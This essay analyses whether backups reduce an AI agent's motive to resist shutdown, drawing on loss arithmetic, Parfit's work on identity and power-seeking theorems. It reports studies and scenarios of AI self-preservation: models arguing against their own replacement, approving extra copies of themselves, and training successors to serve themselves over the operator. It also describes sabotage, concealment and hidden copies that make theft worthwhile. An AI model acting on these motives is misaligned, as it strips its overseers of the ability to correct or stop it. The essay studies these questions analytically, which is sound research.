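|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine restart | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | No |
| Retirement with weights archived | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 97.5 | 48.75 | Yes |
| Pause that outlasts a deadline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Retraining before restart | 0 | any | 40 | 60 | 30 | Yes |

In the routine case, one restart in a thousand fails, and the delay reduces the work done by a thousandth. In the retirement case, the developer keeps the agent's file but will probably never run it. If the developer does run it, half of the agent's opportunities will already be gone. In the deadline case, restoration is certain but comes too late. In the retraining case, the new system has different goals, but its actions happen to achieve 40 points' worth of the old goal.

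If *W* is 0, an agent without a backup loses all 100 points, and a backup removes the fraction *pr* of that loss. This is 99.8 per cent for the routine restart, 2.5 per cent for the archived retirement and zero for the missed deadline. It is also zero for the retraining, because nobody runs the old copy. For any value of *W*, adding one percentage point to *p* reduces the loss by (*rV* − *W*)/100, so a more reliable backup helps only if the restored agent would do more for its goal than would get done without the agent.

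*W* can be below 0 or above *V*. If someone rewrites the book-loving agent in Omohundro's 2008 paper so that it burns books, *W* might be −50, making the loss 150, which is worse than deletion. In the LessWrong Wiki's example of a weaker AI that gives way to a stronger one with the same goal, *W* might be 120. The loss is then −20, so the weaker AI has a reason to welcome the shutdown even if no copy of it exists.

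This argument describes what an agent would have reason to do if it weighed outcomes this way. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same reservation about the general argument from goals, because the instrumental value of continued operation depends on the system and its constraints. There is little evidence that current systems reason this way. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and finds only weak support in both. In one study, a harmful act was the only way for the model to protect its goal, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given.

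### Routine pauses

A backup removes nearly all of an agent's motive to resist a routine restart. With a copy, the agent loses about a five-hundredth of what it would lose without one, and resistance stops being worthwhile once it would sacrifice more than a thousandth of everything the agent hopes to achieve. Almost any resistance would sacrifice more than that, because operators who find that an agent has blocked a maintenance restart are likely to restrict or retrain it, and either would set its goal back much further than the restart. So the agent can accept the restart out of self-interest, without any special obedience or concern for people. Many interruptions to software are of this kind, such as updates and moves between machines.

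Small failure rates add up over many restarts. Suppose operators switch an agent off every night for a year, and one restart in a thousand fails for good. The agent has about a 69 per cent chance of lasting the year, and on average it will run on about 306 of the 365 days. Ignoring the hours it spends switched off, it loses about 16 points if a full year of running is worth 100. Resisting shutdown on any single night isn't worthwhile, but permanently disabling the off switch would be, because a half chance of saving 16 points is worth 8, which is more than the 1 point the agent gives up by trying.

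Good engineering can solve this problem. If only one restart in a million fails, the loss over the year falls to about 0.02 points, and the agent has no reason to interfere with the switch. Fisher's confidence in fail-safe computer systems seems justified here.

### Deadlines and unsaved work

How much an agent loses from a delay depends on its goal. Suppose an agent is shut down for a weekend. If its job is to reduce a factory's energy bills for as long as the factory operates, it loses a weekend's savings, but if it has to submit a bid by Sunday, it fails completely. An agent that values early results more than late ones also loses more from a given delay. Operators can reduce these losses by choosing when to shut the agent down, or by having someone else submit the bid, which raises *W*.

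The agent also loses whatever it has done since the last copy, unless the results exist somewhere else. A report it has already sent to a client survives, but a half-written one may not. The loss can also affect other people. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* imagines that Shriya promises in July to give some lectures in China and then has her accident. The Shriya restored from the March copy doesn't remember the promise and dreads giving the lectures. Schwitzgebel thinks she should perhaps keep the promise, but perhaps not if the copy were five years old. Similarly, if an AI agent was copied on Monday, negotiated a price with a supplier on Tuesday and was then restored from the copy, it wouldn't remember the negotiation, and the supplier might not make the same offer again.

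*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trained language models to cite such losses when arguing against their own shutdown or replacement. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is further training on example answers.) The arguments included accumulated context, adjustment to a particular user, working relationships and unfinished work. Another model then raised topics such as shutdown and replacement in conversations of up to eight turns, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10. The judge gave one conversation an 8 because the model clearly argued for its own continuation, although it neither refused to cooperate nor deceived anyone. The researchers put these arguments into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that models would think of them unprompted. But they are good arguments against relying on a copy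 of the weights alone.

A more complete copy would preserve more of this. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) recommend that developers of the most advanced AIs store the full state of each running system when it ends. They write that saving every step would be ideal but probably far too expensive. If storing even the final states costs too much, they recommend keeping enough data to reconstruct them exactly, including the trained model, its training data, the random seeds and the users' keystrokes. They suggest that spending about 0.1 per cent of an AI's budget on storage may be morally reasonable.

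Their concern is the possible welfare of AIs, but the same practice would raise *r* for any agent that somebody later restarts. It would also remove a minor reason to resist shutdown. An agent whose last copy is a day old has a reason to delay a shutdown until someone saves the day's work. The operator usually wants to keep that work too, so automatic saving would suit both.

### Whether anyone will run the copy

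The agent decides using its own estimate of *p*, which may differ from the true chance of restoration. If restoration would be as quick as in the routine case, but the agent is only 95 per cent confident that anyone will carry it out, its loss is about 5.1. Resisting would then gain it about 2.5 and lose it 1. Accepting the shutdown becomes the better choice only when the agent is at least about 98 per cent confident. Fisher raised this issue of trust.

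An AI has unusually good reasons to distrust what people tell it. *Being honest with AIs*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that people have a lot of control over what an AI remembers and perceives, and that they habitually test AIs on made-up situations. If a message promises that the company will restart an agent on Monday, the agent may have to consider that the whole situation, including the company and the date, was made up for a test.

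An AI also can't directly rely on the legal system to enforce a contract, because it is not a legal person. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses whether developers could pay a misaligned AI, one that is secretly working against them, to cooperate instead. Developers could offer more to make up for the AI's doubts, but an implausibly generous offer might make it more suspicious. It may also trust them less if it knows that people train AIs on false information. A record of kept promises would help, and so would money that a developer has visibly set aside for such deals.

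*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that people can verifiably complete in the near term over deals that depend on long commitments. By that standard, a promise to restart an agent tomorrow morning is much better than a promise to revive an archived model some day, because it is easier to believe. An agent that has been restarted on time every morning for a month has some evidence that its operators keep their promises. But its own experience is a biased sample, because it would not be running to notice if they had failed to restart it. It would learn more from a record of what happened to other agents.

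Redwood Research also proposes an independent foundation, whose trustees would represent the interests of AIs that make deals. The AI would then mainly have to trust the foundation instead of the company that built it. The foundation could pay to run copies of the AI in a data centre, which would raise *p*. It could also give money to a cause the AI favours, which would raise *W*, so the AI would lose less from a shutdown even if nobody ever ran it again. The second use seems more promising for an AI that people distrust, because it doesn't require them to switch the AI back on. Redwood Research admits that binding the trustees might be pretty hard, since the law was not designed for such arrangements.

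### Shutdowns that people order because of the agent's goals

The chance of restoration also depends on why people ordered the shutdown. An operator who stops an agent to replace a faulty disk has good reason to restart the same agent, but one who stops it after discovering that it has been diverting money has good reason to retrain it first or leave it off. Bostrom expects a software agent to protect its present goals, which the second operator wants to remove, so a backup reduces resistance least in the cases where people most need the shutdown to work.

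Suppose 99 of every 100 shutdowns are routine restarts and one is a retraining. If the agent can't tell which kind it is facing, its average loss is about 0.8. Resistance is then worth about 0.4, which doesn't outweigh its downsides, so the agent accepts every shutdown. If the agent can tell, it accepts the 99 restarts and resists the retraining, because resisting it is worth 30. Until the retraining, the agent would have accepted every shutdown, and its operators could easily take that as evidence that it accepts shutdown in general.

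An agent might also try to keep people from finding a reason to shut it down. In a fictional story set in 2028, Redwood Research describes a misaligned model called CoCo-Q that does what people ask most of the time. When it sees a safe opportunity, it quietly sabotages research that might expose its misalignment or lead people to change its goals, but it never openly tries to take control. Backups could encourage this kind of concealment, because an agent that appears to behave well can expect its operators to restore it unchanged. The two studies that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviews don't show how likely this is, because they tested how models reacted to an immediate threat, not whether models would hide their abilities or take preventive action over a long period.

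People might promise to restore even a system whose goals they object to. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe misaligned AIs compensation for the restrictions that public safety requires. If developers preserve copies, they can stop a dangerous system now and compensate it later, once better defences exist. This could work for an agent that is patient and wants something harmless, such as time to study mathematics. But if the agent wants control of the company's servers, no responsible operator will give it that control after a restart, so *r* will be close to 0 even if people keep their promise to run it.

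### Rivals and successors

People and other systems keep acting while an agent is in storage. A trading agent that returns after a year may find that competitors have copied its best strategy and that the strategy no longer makes money. Even when restoration is certain, an agent with only a tenth of its opportunities left has a loss of 90, since *p* is 1 and *r* is 0.1.

This problem is acute for AI systems because developers replace them so quickly. In Redwood Research's analysis, an early misaligned AI should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. It can keep much influence over the future only if one of those successors gains power or prepares the way for another to do so, and if the system that ends up in power furthers the early AI's goals.

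The analysis gives several reasons to doubt that the successor would share the early AI's goals. Many different goals are compatible with good performance in training, so two misaligned AIs are unlikely to end up with the same one. If each AI cares about itself in particular, their goals differ because each cares about a different system. The early AI could try to influence the successor's training, but it would have to work in secret and with little feedback on whether it was succeeding. Its own developers worked under easier conditions and still failed to give it the goals they intended.

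In the model, a successor raises *W* if it has the same goal as the agent and may reduce *r* if it has a different one. An agent that expects a successor with a different goal has a reason to act before it goes into storage.

The agent may still have no good way to act. Redwood Research is mainly interested in early AIs because they have at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future, which makes them more open to a deal. A low chance of success also discourages resisting a shutdown. If resistance succeeds only one time in a hundred, then resisting even the archived retirement, with its loss of 97.5, saves the agent 0.975 on average, which is less than the 1 it loses by resisting. The agent then accepts retirement almost entirely because it is weak, rather than because it has a backup.

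### When the motive moves to the copies

An agent whose prospects depend on a stored file has a reason to care what happens to that file. For the retired agent, raising *p* from 0.05 to 0.95 would be worth 45 points. It could try to raise *p* by guarding the archive, making more copies, or gaining influence over the people who decide whether to run them. An agent with a good backup has less reason to protect the machine it runs on, but may have more reason to protect and multiply its copies.

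How much of the motive a backup removes depends partly on what the AI takes itself to be. *How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that whether an AI agent resists shutdown depends on what counts as shutting it down and on what the agent itself regards as shutdown. An agent that identifies with its weights can lose a server and still consider itself intact if the weights are stored elsewhere, while one that identifies with the running process would not regard even a perfect copy as its own survival.

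Hao and Ho (2026) tested this in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* by training five open models on different answers to the question of what "I" refers to, with 1,200 short dialogues for each answer. In one set, the model learned that it is its file of weights and that it ends when those weights no longer exist anywhere. Other sets identified it with its running process, its family of models, its objective or its preferences. Hao and Ho filtered out anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

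They then described a proposal to replace the model's weights and delete every copy of the old ones. The models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected it 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models. In another scenario, a maintainer proposed to shut down the model's current deployment, delete its weights there, and give its work to either an identical deployment running elsewhere or an unrelated system that could do the job equally well. Hao and Ho also asked whether the models would approve an additional copy of themselves that would not benefit the task. The table gives the average approval rates in per cent.

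| What the model learned to identify with | Shutdown, identical copy takes over | Shutdown, unrelated system takes over | An extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no such training) | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Its weights | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Its model family | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Its objective | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Its preferences | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| Its running process | 11 | 5 | 24 |

Models that identified with their weights became much more willing to accept shutdown if an identical copy remained, as the argument from backups predicts. But the same training also made them approve an extra copy more than three times as often as the untrained models did. Models that identified with their running process rejected shutdown, and whether a copy remained made little difference.

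Hao and Ho's training data contained no explicit preferences, but it did include statements about when the models "end", and in most human writing a person's end is something to avoid. The models may have picked up the preference from that association. Hao and Ho also measured only choices between listed options in imaginary situations. None of the models had access to its own weights or to tools, and the experiment did not test whether any would try to copy itself.

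In a further scenario, the model had built a more capable successor for its operator and was about to retire, with a backup kept. It could train the successor to follow the operator, to be its own continuation, or to obey it and its backup over the operator. Untrained models chose to make the successor follow the operator 96 per cent of the time. Models that identified with their family, objective or preferences did so only 41 to 46 per cent of the time, and trained the successor to be their continuation about as often. Hao and Ho did not compare this with a version without a backup, so the backup may have reduced the effect, but it clearly did not remove it.

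Other AI systems might also protect a system that people want to switch off. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which AI models acted to preserve other models, which the researchers call peer preservation. This behavior was more common when the models knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human concern for others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires the models to share a goal. But if systems protect one another, persuading one instance that its backup is safe may not be enough, because its peers may still object.

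### Who holds the copy

If the developer holds the only copies, the agent has to trust the developer, who can still delete or retrain all of them. If the agent has a copy on a server that the developer can't reach, it doesn't have to trust anyone. It may then accept every shutdown calmly because it loses very little. But the shutdown also no longer serves its purpose, since the same system can continue elsewhere with the same goals. Calm acceptance is therefore reassuring only if the people who order a shutdown also control the copies. A foundation like the one Redwood Research proposes would be an intermediate arrangement. The AI would have to trust the foundation's trustees, and they would need the authority to refuse to run it.

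Copies beyond the developer's reach also give an agent less to lose from risky behaviour. Suppose an agent could steal computing time worth 30 points to its goal, with an even chance that its operators catch it before it gains anything and delete every copy they can find. If they can find them all, the agent risks the 100 points it could otherwise achieve, and the theft has an expected value of −35. If a hidden copy could still achieve 80 points, the agent risks only 20, and the expected value rises to 5, which makes the theft worth attempting.

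Schwitzgebel suggests that Shriya's backup may be why she was so willing to go parachuting despite the dangers. He also asks whether her restored copy should go to prison for a crime the original committed after making the backup. A commenter on the essay thought it must. If the copy were not liable, and Shriya did not mind which of them carried on, she could commit the crime and then escape punishment by restoring herself.

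Bostrom and Shulman see the same difficulty on a larger scale. Legal penalties rely on the threat of personal punishment to deter individuals, and this fails for groups of minds willing to sacrifice members for a collective goal. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties may have to target the group's goals or the people who created it. Even then, a group spread over several countries might survive anything a single government did to it.

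## Whether a restored copy is the same agent

The comparison with sleep assumes that the restored program is the same agent that ran before the shutdown. People don't doubt that a sleeper wakes up as the same person. She keeps the same body, her brain stays active through the night, and she remembers the previous evening. A restored program may start on a different machine, after weeks in which nothing ran, and without its latest memories. An operator can also start two copies from the same backup.

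The gap in time is probably the least important of these differences. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes a gold watch that spends a month in pieces on a repairer's shelf. Its owner still has the watch he got as a boy, though philosophers may disagree about whether it existed during that month. A program that pauses and resumes on its own machine is like the watch, since it has the same parts before and after the gap. If the machine burns down and an operator loads the program onto another one, the program runs on different parts.

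### The teletransporter and the branch line

Parfit's best-known thought experiment also involves replacing the parts. He imagines stepping into a cubicle on Earth and pressing a button. A scanner records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body, then sends the record to Mars by radio. A machine there uses new matter to build an exact copy, including the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. The copy seems to remember pressing the button. Some readers of science fiction think this is the fastest way to travel, while others think the traveller dies and somebody exactly like him takes his place.

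In a second version, which Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, he presses the button and stays awake. A new scanner has recorded him without destroying him, and his replica is already on Mars. But the scanner has damaged his heart, and he will die within days. Over a video link, the replica promises to look after his children and finish his book. Parfit admits that this would console him only a little. When he pinches himself, the replica feels nothing, so they clearly seem to be two people.

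"The same" has two meanings here. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, its color changes but it is still the same ball, which is numerical identity. The replica is exactly like Parfit, and the dispute is about whether it is Parfit. A perfect backup likewise guarantees only that the restored program is exactly like the old one.

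Under the psychological criterion, a restored copy is the same agent if it is psychologically continuous with the original, and the continuity has the right kind of cause and has not branched. Continuity depends on connections such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. Parfit calls a person today and a person yesterday strongly connected if they have at least half as many of these connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so it can link someone to who they were twenty years ago even if they remember little of any particular day from then. The narrow version of the criterion accepts only the normal cause of continuity, which in people includes the survival of the brain. A wider version accepts any reliable cause, and a well-run backup system would presumably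 qualify.

Parfit thinks we don't have to choose between these versions. He compares a person to a club that stops meeting and, years later, starts again with the same name, the same rules and some of the old members. Unless the original club had a rule about reconvening, there may be no answer to whether this is the same club, even for someone who knows everything that happened. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he argues that once we know all the physical and psychological facts, questions about whether a future person would be me are only questions about language.

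Parfit holds that what matters is the psychological relation itself, even when it lacks its usual cause, so being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. *A Response* (Parfit, 1987) also draws the reverse conclusion, that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated, because the deep further fact that people hope will carry them into the future never existed. Parfit found this hard to keep believing, and his old belief came back when he forgot the arguments.

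### Why a copy might be someone else

According to the physical criterion, a person survives only if enough of the same brain survives, so the teletransporter kills everyone who uses it. It is unclear how this criterion would apply to software, which has no obvious equivalent of a brain. If the hardware counted as the brain, an agent would die every time an operator moved it to another server.

Bernard Williams's objection, known as the reduplication argument in the course notes *Reading Williams* (1999), applies more directly to software. A process that can make one replica can make two. The two replicas are distinct, so they can't both be the original, and since neither has the better claim, neither is. It would be strange if a single replica were the original only until someone made another, so even a single replica is just a likeness.

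Williams also distinguished person types from person tokens. *Middlemarch* is a type, and each printed copy is a token, so burning one copy does not destroy the novel. If a person is a token, a backup preserves only the type. That may be enough for a word processor, but the argument from backups depends on the AI itself surviving.

According to Parfit, the philosopher David Lewis held that if a person divides, there were two people all along, who shared their early stages. Parfit himself would say instead that the original has everything that matters in survival, twice over. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* describe this as surviving as each of two people without being identical to either. Parfit's view seems more sensible than treating division as death, but it means giving up the claim that the restored agent is the same one.

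### When the answer affects behaviour

If a robot's goal is for coffee to be fetched, it doesn't matter to the robot whether a restored copy would be the same agent. It only needs something to exist later that has the same goal and can carry a cup. The question does matter if the robot's goal is to fetch the coffee itself or to go on existing. That robot can't work out what it would lose in a shutdown without knowing whether a restored copy would be the same agent.

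Parfit distinguishes two kinds of concern that people have about their own future. Derivative concern comes from their other aims, as when someone wants to stay active in order to protect her family. Direct concern includes the dread of pain and death. He thought that accepting his view might weaken direct concern but would leave derivative concern unchanged. An instrumental reason to keep running is derivative. So persuading an AI that a replica is as good as survival might weaken its motive to avoid shutdown if it valued its own existence, but not if it were a robot that wanted to keep running only because it expected the coffee it was delivering to go cold otherwise.

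Suppose an operator restores the robot from a week-old copy. If the robot's goal is to deliver coffee, it loses a week of learning and may bring the wrong coffee until someone corrects it. If it values its own existence, it must also consider that the restored robot will remember nothing it did after the copy was made. Parfit once took sleeping pills that had a similar effect. He stayed awake for an hour, but the next morning he couldn't remember the second half of it. Hardly anyone would call taking the pill a kind of death. A robot that reasoned this way would regard the lost week as a longer memory loss of the same kind. A robot that identified with its running process would think that it had ended and that the restored robot was something else.

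Now suppose the operator restores two copies at once, and the owner wants one cup. If the goal is that coffee be fetched, the second robot is a spare, and either will stand aside for the other. If the goal is "that I fetch it", the robot's attitude before the shutdown depends on how it counts. Let a successful trip be worth 100 points to it, and suppose one of the two copies is sure to succeed:

- If it counts both copies as itself, it expects 100 points.
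- If it counts only one, and can't tell which, it expects 50.
- If it thinks that branching ends it, it expects 0, as it would if the operator deleted every copy.

A robot that doesn't count a restored copy as itself would have a reason to resist a precaution that reassures a robot that does. Copies may also come into conflict after the restart. If two copies each want to fetch the coffee themselves, each loses when the other succeeds, even though they shared the same past and goal an hour earlier. Laurent Orseau has mathematically modelled agents that can copy themselves.

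In the last case, two instances are already running and the operator deletes one. For the outcome goal, the deletion matters only if there was work for both. For a goal about the robot itself, this is the Branch-Line Case, except that one of the two is ended by an operator instead of a damaged heart. The surviving instance has none of the experiences the other had after they separated, so deletion after a minute loses much less than deletion after a year.

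*Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that Parfit's psychological relation also holds between branches, so one branch would survive in the other. The paper treats this as a problem for Parfit, since the relation may then not capture what people ordinarily mean by survival. An agent that still accepted the relation as survival would have a reason to let the operator delete it, but an agent that thought of itself as one particular copy (a token) would not.

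If Parfit is right, some of these questions have no answer for the robot to discover, however intelligent it is. But it still has to act, and what it does will depend on what counts as "itself" under its goal. Designers could try to specify what counts as an agent's continuation, much as a club can adopt a rule about reconvening. If they don't, training may determine this by accident.

### What "the AI" refers to in a language model

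The researcher Jan Kulveit named *The Pando Problem* after Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah with around 47,000 genetically identical trees growing from one root system. Each tree is an individual in that someone can fell it without felling the others, but the whole grove is also a single organism. Kulveit thinks AI systems are often more like this than like people, and he lists several things that "the AI" could mean. Each would end in a different way and need a different kind of backup.

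| What "the AI" means | What would end it | What would preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| One conversational instance | Losing its context | The saved context, run on the same weights |
| The model | Deleting every copy of the weights | A copy of the weights |
| The model family | A break in the line of updates | A successor with a similar character |
| The character | Retraining it away, or removing the instructions that produce it | Enough examples of its behaviour to train another model |
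| The collective of similar AIs | Ending or changing nearly all of them | The remaining systems |

The character is the oddest of these because it and the weights can each exist without the other. The weights that produce the polite assistant Claude could also produce a sneaky character, whom Kulveit calls Fraud. With enough data, he thinks, developers could also recreate a character fairly faithfully by training a different model. He compares this to a tulku, a reincarnated lama in Tibetan Buddhism, whom others raise from childhood as the person he was.

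Kulveit asked ChatGPT 4.5 to write stories from its own perspective. In one, an AI character asks a user to save their conversations and train a freely available model on them, adding that it isn't asking anyone to steal the company's weights. Kulveit offers the story only as some evidence that models can think this way, and he accepts that the context was full of speculation about identity. But if a character did try to preserve itself like this, a developer's promise to archive the weights would not address its concern, and the backups that mattered to it could be on users' own computers.

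Restoration can also bring back the memories without the character. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates an incident with an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In one experiment, the researchers supplied the Paul persona when they created a session, left it out when they resumed the session, and restored it on the next turn. Without the persona, the model sometimes gave replies such as "I'm Claude", although it still had the record of having been Paul.

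This is roughly the reverse of restoring a model from its weights alone, which brings back its trained character without its memories. Both cases can arise in routine work on AI agents. John Locke thought that memory makes someone the same person, so on his view Paul might have survived. Parfit allows that other kinds of continuity, such as continuity of character, could preserve a person through complete amnesia, so a model restored from its weights might also survive.

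A model may not have a settled view of what it is. Kulveit warns that people tend to overestimate how stable and coherent AI systems are, because their behaviour depends so much on context. A model might treat itself as its weights in one conversation and as a character in another. He also thinks people underestimate how easily similar systems might coordinate. He gives the example of trying to make one's own hands fence with toothpicks. A real fight is hard because each hand has too much information about the other. Two instances of one model might likewise compete poorly, even if an operator set them against each other.

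Whether two AIs count as the same agent may depend more on how training rewards them than on what they have in common. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* points out that two instances of GPT could work on separate parts of a mathematics problem and receive a reward for their combined result. Two different models, such as Claude and GPT, could also take turns in one conversation and receive a shared reward. Training of this kind encourages each participant to help the other. Two instances with identical weights would lack this incentive if developers rewarded them separately.

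### Whether an upgrade counts as survival

An upgrade is harder to assess than a restoration because it is meant to produce a different system. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would often have good reasons not to. People who fear AI usually base their concerns on the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses and on the difficulty of giving a system the goals one wants. Salib observes that these concerns also apply to an AI considering whether to create a more capable one.

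In Salib's example, an AI rewarded for making paper clips builds a better version of itself. If each system cares only about the paper clips that it makes, the new one has a reason to eliminate the old one as a rival for metal. He thinks exact copies could have the same problem. That depends largely on how the goal refers to its owner. If the goal names the original AI, as in "maximise the metal that AI1 bends", a copy with exactly the same goal would work for the original, but if the goal uses the word "I", the copy would work for itself.

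Salib expects goals about oneself to be the default because developers usually have to reward a system for what it does, not for what others do. That inference is weaker than he suggests. For a coffee robot, the goals "coffee gets fetched" and "I fetch coffee" can be told apart only when another robot fetches the coffee first. If the robot trains alone, both goals earn the same reward on every trip, so the reward does not determine which one it learns.

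Salib's own discussion of how learned goals depart from rewarded ones supports this doubt. He describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Training always had more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key it could. When researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, the paper-clip AI might have learned to value bending metal, while its successor might find that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would consider it a failure.

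He says his point is about preserving goals and that questions of metaphysical identity can be set aside. This is right for an agent with a goal about outcomes. Such an agent loses nothing by being replaced if its successor shares that goal. If the successor has a different goal, it doesn't help that it counts as "the same AI".

An agent that wants to keep existing has to decide how much change it can survive. Parfit imagines a series of cases in which surgeons replace his cells with cells like those of Greta Garbo at thirty, a few more in each case. In the first case the surgeons replace nothing, and in the last there is only a replica of Garbo. He finds it very hard to believe that, at some point in between, replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death. A model that developers retrain in small steps is in much the same position. If each update kept 99 per cent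 of its dispositions, and each loss was permanent, about 37 per cent of the original dispositions would remain after a hundred updates.

An agent that cared only about psychological continuity could accept each of those updates, because each version is strongly connected to the one before. An agent that wanted to protect its present goals would have a reason to object to the first update if it could foresee the hundredth. Some agents would even welcome the change. Bostrom notes that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

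Salib predicts that AI progress will level off for a time once systems reach roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He thinks they will be able to recognise the danger of a more capable successor well before they can control its goals. Developers can keep training successors whether or not the present system would choose to, so continued progress would not by itself refute him. An AI that recognised this danger would have a reason to resist retirement as well as self-improvement. Salib allows that it might gladly accept replacement if the successor were perfectly aligned with its highest priorities. To be sure of that, it would have to find its own learned goals among billions of numbers, and its developers don't know how to do that either.

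## What mathematical models of shutdown and copying show

Bostrom claims that a wide range of goals favour staying in operation. This is hard to test with examples, because it is easy to think of goals that do and goals that don't. Several researchers have instead expressed the claim mathematically. Some count how many goals favour staying in operation and how many don't, and others prove what an agent with certain preferences would do if it could interfere with its off switch. Their results depend heavily on how they represent goals, and most of them assume that an agent stays off once it is switched off.

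The usual framework is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). At each step, the world is in one of a set of states and the agent chooses an action. The state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, usually counting later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so if γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full amount. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward, after any discounting.

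Modellers usually represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls a 1-cycle. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a set of "safe states" that the agent can't leave. In its example, an agent trained on an open-ended game will probably avoid moves that end the game because it can get no reward afterwards.

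### Counting reward functions

The best-known result comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* by Alexander Turner and colleagues (preprint 2019, published 2021). To illustrate its argument, suppose a robot can shut down for good, settle in the kitchen or settle in the garage. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so it goes wherever the reward per step is highest. Three different rewards, such as 10, 4 and 1, can be assigned to "off", the kitchen and the garage in six ways. The robot shuts down in the two where "off" gets the 10, and stays on in the other four.

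If a reward function makes shutting down best, swapping the rewards for "off" and the kitchen gives a reward function that makes the kitchen best, and swapping the rewards for "off" and the garage gives one that makes the garage best. So each reward function that favours shutdown has two counterparts that favour staying on. If the robot could choose between nine rooms, each would have nine counterparts, and only one reward function in ten would favour shutdown.

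Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this. In environments with the right symmetries, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function's rewards favour the branch with more options as favour the other branch. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the version closest to the robot's case. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward does best by heading for the larger set of possible final states. In this theory, an agent's power in a state is how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions, so staying on counts as seeking power compared with shutting down.

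The theorem counts reward functions, but developers don't pick them at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* observes that it takes a very particular reward function to encourage an agent to shut down, but such a function can be easy to write. A developer could give the "off" state a reward of 10. The robot would then shut down at once and never clean anything, so the difficulty is to find a reward function under which it does its work and also lets people stop it. The theorem doesn't show how hard that is.

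It also concerns optimal policies, and a trained network's policy may not be optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which reviews these results, notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. He and Prasad Tadepalli had by then extended the theory to "retargetable" decision-makers, whose objective can be changed within a family of goals. The extension covers agents that are far from optimal, but it still counts goals and does not show which ones training produces.

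### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They assume that the agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They then prove that, in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

As Thorstad explains the model, training requires the learned reward function to produce the best behaviour in the states the agent visited, but doesn't constrain the rewards of any other states. In the new situation, one action leads to a terminal "off" state, and the others lead to further states the agent has never visited. Some of these are recurrent, meaning the agent has a policy that is guaranteed to return it to them.

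Suppose the learned reward function gives 1 point per step for being off and half a point per step for sitting in a workshop. The workshop is five unrewarded steps away, and the agent can stay there. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, shutting down is worth 100 and going to the workshop about 48, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 50 and going to the workshop about 95, so the agent goes to the workshop. Training gave no information about either state, so it can't have favoured the first reward function over the second.

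The swap makes the agent prefer the workshop to shutdown only if the agent doesn't discount future reward too heavily. If γ were 0.8, shutting down would be worth 2.5 after the swap and the workshop only about 1.6, because the agent would discount the workshop's reward over the five-step journey. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem therefore requires γ to be sufficiently high. When it is, more recurrent states allow more swaps. If there were nine workshops like this one, shutdown would be the best choice for only about one in ten of the rearranged reward functions.

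Turning this result into a prediction requires assuming that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits it. Thorstad rejects this assumption. He imagines an agent that has learned from experience not to steal goats or garden snakes, and then comes across an unattended albino snake. If all the reward functions that fit its training were equally likely, the agent would be no more likely to leave the snake than to steal it. Real models do much better because they learn what theft is and apply the concept to new cases. Thorstad thinks a model could similarly learn that it should honour shutdown requests, and apply this to requests unlike any in its training.

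Thorstad is right that the equal-likelihood assumption describes trained models poorly. But his objection doesn't show which lesson a model will apply in a new situation. An agent trained to get past obstacles, as in Palisade Research's explanation, might treat a shutdown as another obstacle, and would then resist more reliably than the theorem predicts. Thorstad accepts that training may currently contain too few shutdown requests, and that adding more could improve safety. He points out that this is an empirical worry about training data, and that the theorem doesn't support it.

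Developers can restart an agent thousands of times during training and reward it for working well across the interruptions, so it might learn to accept restarts reliably. They can't train it on permanent deletion in the same way, because no agent would be left to train. Its attitude to deletion might therefore depend on how it generalises from the training it did receive.

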